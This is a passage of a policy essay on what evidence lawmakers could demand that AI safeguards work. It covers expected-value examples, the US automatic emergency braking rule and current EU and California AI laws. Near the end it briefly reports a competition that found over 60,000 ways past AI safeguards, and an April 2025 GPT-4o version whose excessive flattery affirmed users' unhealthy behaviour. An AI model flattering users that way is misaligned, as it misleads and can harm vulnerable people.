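The rating system would need some adjustment for AI. Developers replace their models so often that a strict panel would lower almost every rating for indirectness. If nearly all AI controls were rated low or very low, the ratings would hardly help anyone choose between them. A panel could limit this problem by checking whether the result had held across several models.

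### A decision over five years

GRADE does not calculate whether a government should act now or wait for a trial, but a simple example can show how to do so. Suppose a government is planning for five years. A harm costs society $100 million a year, and a control would cost $10 million a year. Experts think there is a 40 per cent chance that the control would halve the harm and a 60 per cent chance that it would do nothing.

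If the regulator mandates the control at once, it can expect to prevent 0.4 × $50 million = $20 million of harm a year. The control costs $10 million a year, so the expected net benefit is $10 million a year, or $50 million over five years.

It could instead spend $2 million on a perfect one-year trial and mandate the control only if it works. There would be no benefit in the first year. There is a 40 per cent chance that the control works, which would bring a net gain of $40 million in each of the other four years. Otherwise, there would be no gain or loss in those years. The expected total is 0.4 × 4 × $40 million − $2 million = $62 million.

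A third option is to make the control compulsory for a random half of firms in the first year, spend the same $2 million comparing the two halves, and then extend or repeal the rule. This would provide all of the information while keeping half of the first year's expected gain.

| Policy ($ million) | Year 1 | Years 2–5 | Study | Expected net benefit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mandate for everyone at once | 10 | 40 | 0 | 50 |
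| Trial first, then mandate only if the control works | 0 | 64 | −2 | 62 |
| Mandate for a random half, then extend or repeal | 5 | 64 | −2 | 67 |
| Mandate for a random half, then extend to everyone whatever the result | 5 | 40 | −2 | 43 |

The last row applies if nobody can repeal the rule. The government then pays for a study that cannot change its decision, and delays half of the benefit to run it. If the rule were permanent for the first half of firms but the government extended it to the others only after a good result, the total would be $55 million.

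If the government covers everyone in the first year, it has no comparison group and only before-and-after figures to judge the control by. If it could cover everyone that year and still find out whether the control works, that would be better than any of these options, at $72 million.

How likely does the control have to be to work before an immediate mandate makes sense? Compared with doing nothing for the whole five years, the answer is

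p > annual cost / annual harm prevented if it works = 10 / 50 = 20 per cent

A 20 per cent chance that a safeguard works is not scientific proof. An immediate mandate for everyone is better than a mandate for a randomly chosen half only if that chance is above about 66 per cent. The evidence standard therefore depends on the government's other options, and a government that can run a phased mandate has reason to demand stronger evidence before requiring the safeguard for everyone at once.

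The example assumes that the control works equally well everywhere, that starting and stopping it costs nothing, that harm does not move from one half of the firms to the other, and that everything that matters can be measured in money. It also assumes that the trial is quick and never wrong, which favours waiting. If the trial takes two years, waiting for it is worth $46 million instead of $62 million, which is less than an immediate mandate is worth. If the trial takes one year but detects a working control only 80 per cent of the time and approves a useless one 5 per cent of the time, waiting is worth $48 million. Mandating the control for a random half of firms is worth $56 million in the first case and $53 million in the second, more than an immediate mandate in both.

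The size of the harm matters even more. In the next table, the trial is again perfect, and the control still costs $10 million a year and has a 40 per cent chance of halving the harm.

| Annual harm without the control ($ million) | Mandate at once | Trial first | Random half first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 | −10 | 14 | 13 |
| 100 | 50 | 62 | 67 |
| 200 | 150 | 142 | 157 |
| 400 | 350 | 302 | 337 |

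If the harm exceeds $160 million a year, mandating the control at once is better than waiting for the trial. If it exceeds $270 million, even leaving half of the firms out for a year is a mistake. At $400 million, a year without the control forgoes an expected $70 million, while the trial saves only $24 million that the government might have wasted on a useless control. At $40 million, an immediate mandate loses money and the trial is the best choice.

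### Building the test into the law

A provisional mandate is a rule with an expiry date and a planned evaluation. The law should specify the outcome, the comparison and the size of effect that would justify keeping the rule. Otherwise, supporters of the rule can look for a favourable measure afterwards.

The default also determines who has to produce the evidence. A rule's supporters do if it lapses unless lawmakers renew it, and its opponents do if it continues until lawmakers repeal it. Repeal is hard because vendors sell compliance products, and firms that have already paid for a control may not want new competitors to go without it. In the five-year example, being able to act on a bad result is worth $24 million, the difference between $67 million and $43 million.

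Firms may object to a lottery that burdens them and spares their rivals. A staggered rollout in random order makes the unfairness temporary. For controls on a chatbot, the law could instead require every large provider to apply the safeguard to a random selection of its own users, so that all carry the same burden. Like the process rules that Casper and colleagues want, this would oblige providers to produce evidence, but the evidence would measure the safeguard's effect. Providers would need outside ethical review and permission to stop the trial early.

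*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) recommends studying the effects of AI on mental health through real-world trials with a cautious, gradual rollout. New drugs are tested this way, starting with small controlled studies that researchers widen step by step. Researchers could test a safeguard similarly, first with a few thousand volunteers and later with a random share of all users.

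A firm that expects a provisional rule to lapse may install the cheapest version of the control that will pass inspection. The evaluation would then test only that version, and lawmakers might drop a control that would have worked if firms had implemented it properly.

### Having a control and running it well

The main argument against mandating particular controls is that firms may implement them poorly. In *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?*, Woods and Seymour conclude from their review of cybersecurity studies that how a firm implements a control matters more than whether the firm has one. They therefore think laws requiring specific controls are unlikely to reduce risk. They contrast security controls with vaccines, which factories make to one standard and doctors give in measured doses.

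Their example is installing security updates. If a government required firms to fix every known weakness within a set number of days, firms would spend most of their effort on fixes that prevent no attacks, because attackers never use about 95 per cent of known weaknesses. A rule that covered only severe weaknesses would do little better, because the usual severity score is a poor guide to which ones attackers will use.

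The US government instead paid for information that helps firms do the work well. It sponsors a public catalogue of software weaknesses and a centre that helps vendors respond to them, and later added a list of weaknesses that criminals are known to have used. Woods and Seymour suggest that this support may partly explain why updating software promptly ranks so high in the studies they reviewed. A comparable service for AI could tell developers which methods people are using to defeat safeguards, though it would have to avoid teaching those methods to everyone else.

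The review does not show that mandates fail, because none of its studies compared firms under a mandate with similar firms outside it. The studies compared firms with and without controls, and most of those firms had chosen their own controls. The idea that reluctant firms would implement a control badly is a reasonable prediction rather than a finding of the review.

The prediction is also more convincing for some AI controls than for others. Human review depends on thousands of employers, any of which can give reviewers too many cases and too little time. A rule that only requires "human review" would probably lead to many hurried reviews. A content filter in a large chatbot is more like the vaccine, because one developer builds it and every user gets the same version. A regulator can test that version directly and require it to meet a performance standard, rather than just requiring that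 a filter exist.

### Automatic emergency braking

Automatic emergency braking applies a car's brakes when sensors detect an imminent crash and the driver doesn't react. It is a well-documented example of a control that went from outcome studies to a law that sets performance requirements.

Early evidence for automatic braking came from insurance claims. In 2011 the Highway Loss Data Institute found that a Volvo model with low-speed automatic braking had about a quarter fewer claims for damage to other people's property than comparable cars. Volvo buyers may well be unusually careful drivers, so this was at best suggestive evidence that the braking system reduced claims.

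In 2016, 20 manufacturers promised to fit automatic braking to at least 95 per cent of their new cars and light trucks in the United States. They negotiated the promise with IIHS, a research institute that insurers fund, and the regulator, NHTSA. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that the manufacturers have now met the last target, for heavier pickups and vans. The required performance was modest. A system could qualify by taking 10 miles per hour off the car's speed in one of two tests, run at 12 and 25 miles per hour.

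As automatic brakes became more common, cars with and without them shared the same roads, so researchers could compare the two. F&I Magazine's *Automatic Brakes Cut Crashes, Studies Say* describes an IIHS study of crashes in 25 states from 2017 to 2020, in which pickups with the brakes rear-ended other vehicles 43 per cent less often than pickups without them.

A much larger study came from PARTS, a partnership in which manufacturers and NHTSA pool their data. Manufacturers supplied data on about 98 million vehicles from 168 models, according to NHTSA's *Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety*. MITRE's *PARTS partnering to advance traffic safety* (2025) reports that cars with automatic braking had 49 per cent fewer crashes into the back of another vehicle. The reduction was 46 per cent for model years 2015–2017 and 52 per cent for 2021–2023.

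Confounding is a less likely explanation here than in most company surveys. MITRE also found that systems designed to detect pedestrians reduced crashes with people outside vehicles by only 9 per cent. Careful drivers should hit fewer pedestrians as well as fewer cars, so carefulness alone probably doesn't explain why crashes with cars fell by 49 per cent and those with pedestrians by only 9 per cent. The effect was also larger in newer cars, which is consistent with the brakes being responsible, since the technology improved over those years.

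Congress acted without waiting for the larger study. According to NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), a law passed in November 2021 ordered the regulator to make the brakes compulsory and set minimum performance standards. NHTSA proposed a rule in June 2023 and issued the final version in May 2024. The rule is far stricter than the manufacturers' promise: a car must avoid hitting another vehicle at up to 62 miles per hour, and its system must detect pedestrians in the dark.

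The automatic emergency braking rule, FMVSS 127, has not taken effect. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) said in April that litigation and a freeze by the Trump administration had left manufacturers unsure whether it ever would. On 24 November, NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline from September 2029 to September 2031 (*Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*). In preliminary tests, model year 2025 cars had trouble avoiding contact at high speed and in poor light. The proposal is open for comment, and NHTSA has asked for data on how often the systems brake when nothing is there.

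The campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety calls the plan "an unnecessary delay" that endangers road users (quoted in Perez, 2026, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*). The 49 per cent figure does not show whether the group is right, because it describes the systems that manufacturers chose to install, and nearly all new cars already have one. The delay loses only the extra benefit of a better system. For example, if stricter systems prevented 60 per cent of rear-end crashes instead of 52, cars that met the rule would have about a sixth fewer of these crashes than recent models do. To decide whether that reduction justifies an earlier deadline, NHTSA needs to know how many crashes the unnecessary braking would cause.

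Nearly ten years would pass between Congress's order and the new deadline. An AI rule that took as long would arrive many generations of models late. Car makers also created a comparison group without meaning to, because old cars stay on the road for years. An AI developer that turns on a new filter for all users at once leaves no such group, so lawmakers who want evidence of the same quality have to arrange for one.

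### What AI laws now ask companies to show

Since 1962, US law has required companies to show in well-controlled studies that a new drug is effective before they sell it. The main AI laws don't require comparable evidence that safeguards work.

| Rule | What it asks for | Evidence that harm falls? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | Evaluate and attack-test the model, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents | No |
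| EU code of practice, a voluntary way to comply with those duties | A written safety framework, and a report on each model arguing that the remaining risk is acceptable | A reasoned argument with test results, but no measured effect |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and summaries of risk assessments, and report critical incidents | No |
| California's SB 243, on companion chatbots | Have a procedure for users who mention suicide, and remind known minors at least every three hours to take a break | No |

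SB 53 mostly requires documentation. A developer can choose its own safeguards, as long as it describes them publicly, follows its own framework and doesn't make misleading claims about the risks. The EU code goes further by requiring developers that sign it to test their safeguards against people who try to defeat them and to explain why the results are good enough. This is close to a safety case and, as with a safety case, good test results don't establish that the safeguards reduce harm.

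SB 243 is the only one of the four that prescribes controls in detail, yet it requires the least evidence. No public trial shows that a break reminder makes teenagers safer. The requirement may still be sensible, because a reminder costs almost nothing to add and is unlikely to hurt anyone, so even a small chance of benefit would justify it. Requiring a chatbot to stop responding when a user mentions suicide would need much better evidence, because it could easily do harm.

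From July 2027, SB 243 will also require companies to report each year how many times they referred users to a crisis service. Like other raw counts, this number will be hard to interpret. Companies could learn far more from an experiment the law already allows. It requires reminders at least every three hours, so a provider could show them every hour to a random half of its teenage users and every three hours to the rest, then ask both groups how they are sleeping.

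In February 2025, Casper and colleagues found that the EU had fully adopted nine of their 15 measures and that the US federal government had adopted one. California has since adopted several of them through SB 53. Governments are therefore learning more about what developers do to limit risk, but they do not yet require anyone to measure whether those efforts work.

### Catastrophic risks

For harms such as an AI-assisted biological attack, lawmakers will not have outcome data in time, so they have to rely on an account of how the safeguard would stop an attack, on red-teaming, and on safety cases that combine the two. Regulators of nuclear power and aviation have long accepted such analyses of accidents that haven't happened.

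Bengio, Clare and colleagues point out that other safety-critical systems often have to meet numerical reliability thresholds, but nobody can yet give a robust figure for how likely an AI system is to avoid a particular harmful behaviour. The *Singapore Consensus* adds that a model may be capable of worse behaviour than testers find. It cites a competition in which participants found more than 60,000 ways past the safeguards of 19 AI systems in public use. It also notes that OpenAI's tests before release missed the excessive flattery of an April 2025 version of GPT-4o, which affirmed some users' unhealthy behaviour.

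Expected costs can justify a mandate even when the evidence that a safeguard works is weak. Suppose an attack would happen once in 50 years on average and do $50 billion of damage, which is $1 billion a year. If a safeguard worked, it would halve the risk and prevent $500 million of damage a year. If it costs $20 million a year, it needs only a 4 per cent chance of working to justify that cost.

Critics can fairly object that this test lets almost anything through. If the supposed damage is $1 trillion, the required chance of working falls to 0.2 per cent, or 1 in 500. Few people could say with confidence that a product's chance is lower than that, so a vendor could get a useless product through by describing a bad enough disaster. Opposing policies could also both pass, such as a ban on releasing open models to keep them from attackers and a requirement to release them to help defenders.

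The calculation assumes that a safeguard which fails to reduce the risk has no effect, but it could raise the risk instead. This partly answers the objection. A filter, for example, could raise the risk by blocking researchers who are developing a vaccine, or by giving a government false confidence. If a safeguard has a 4 per cent chance of halving the risk and a 4 per cent chance of raising it by half, its expected benefit is zero, even before subtracting its cost. When the probabilities are small, evidence about whether the safeguard lowers or raises the risk is therefore essential, however large the possible harm.

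Mechanism and testing can supply that evidence if the claims they support could be proved wrong. Casper and colleagues cite the ozone layer, where scientists predicted damage before anyone had detected it, and the prediction led others to look. Similarly, a red team can test a claim that a filter delays novices by several weeks by trying to get through in a day, but it can't test a claim that the filter "supports a culture of safety" this way.

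Lawmakers should accept a safety case in place of outcome data only for harms that are too rare to count. Outsiders with no stake in the release should challenge the case before a regulator accepts it, and the developer should have to renew it when the model or its safeguards change. The developer could also state in the case which findings would invalidate it. For example, if a developer has argued that nobody can get past its safeguards in less than two weeks, and a tester does it in an afternoon, the permission based on that argument should lapse.
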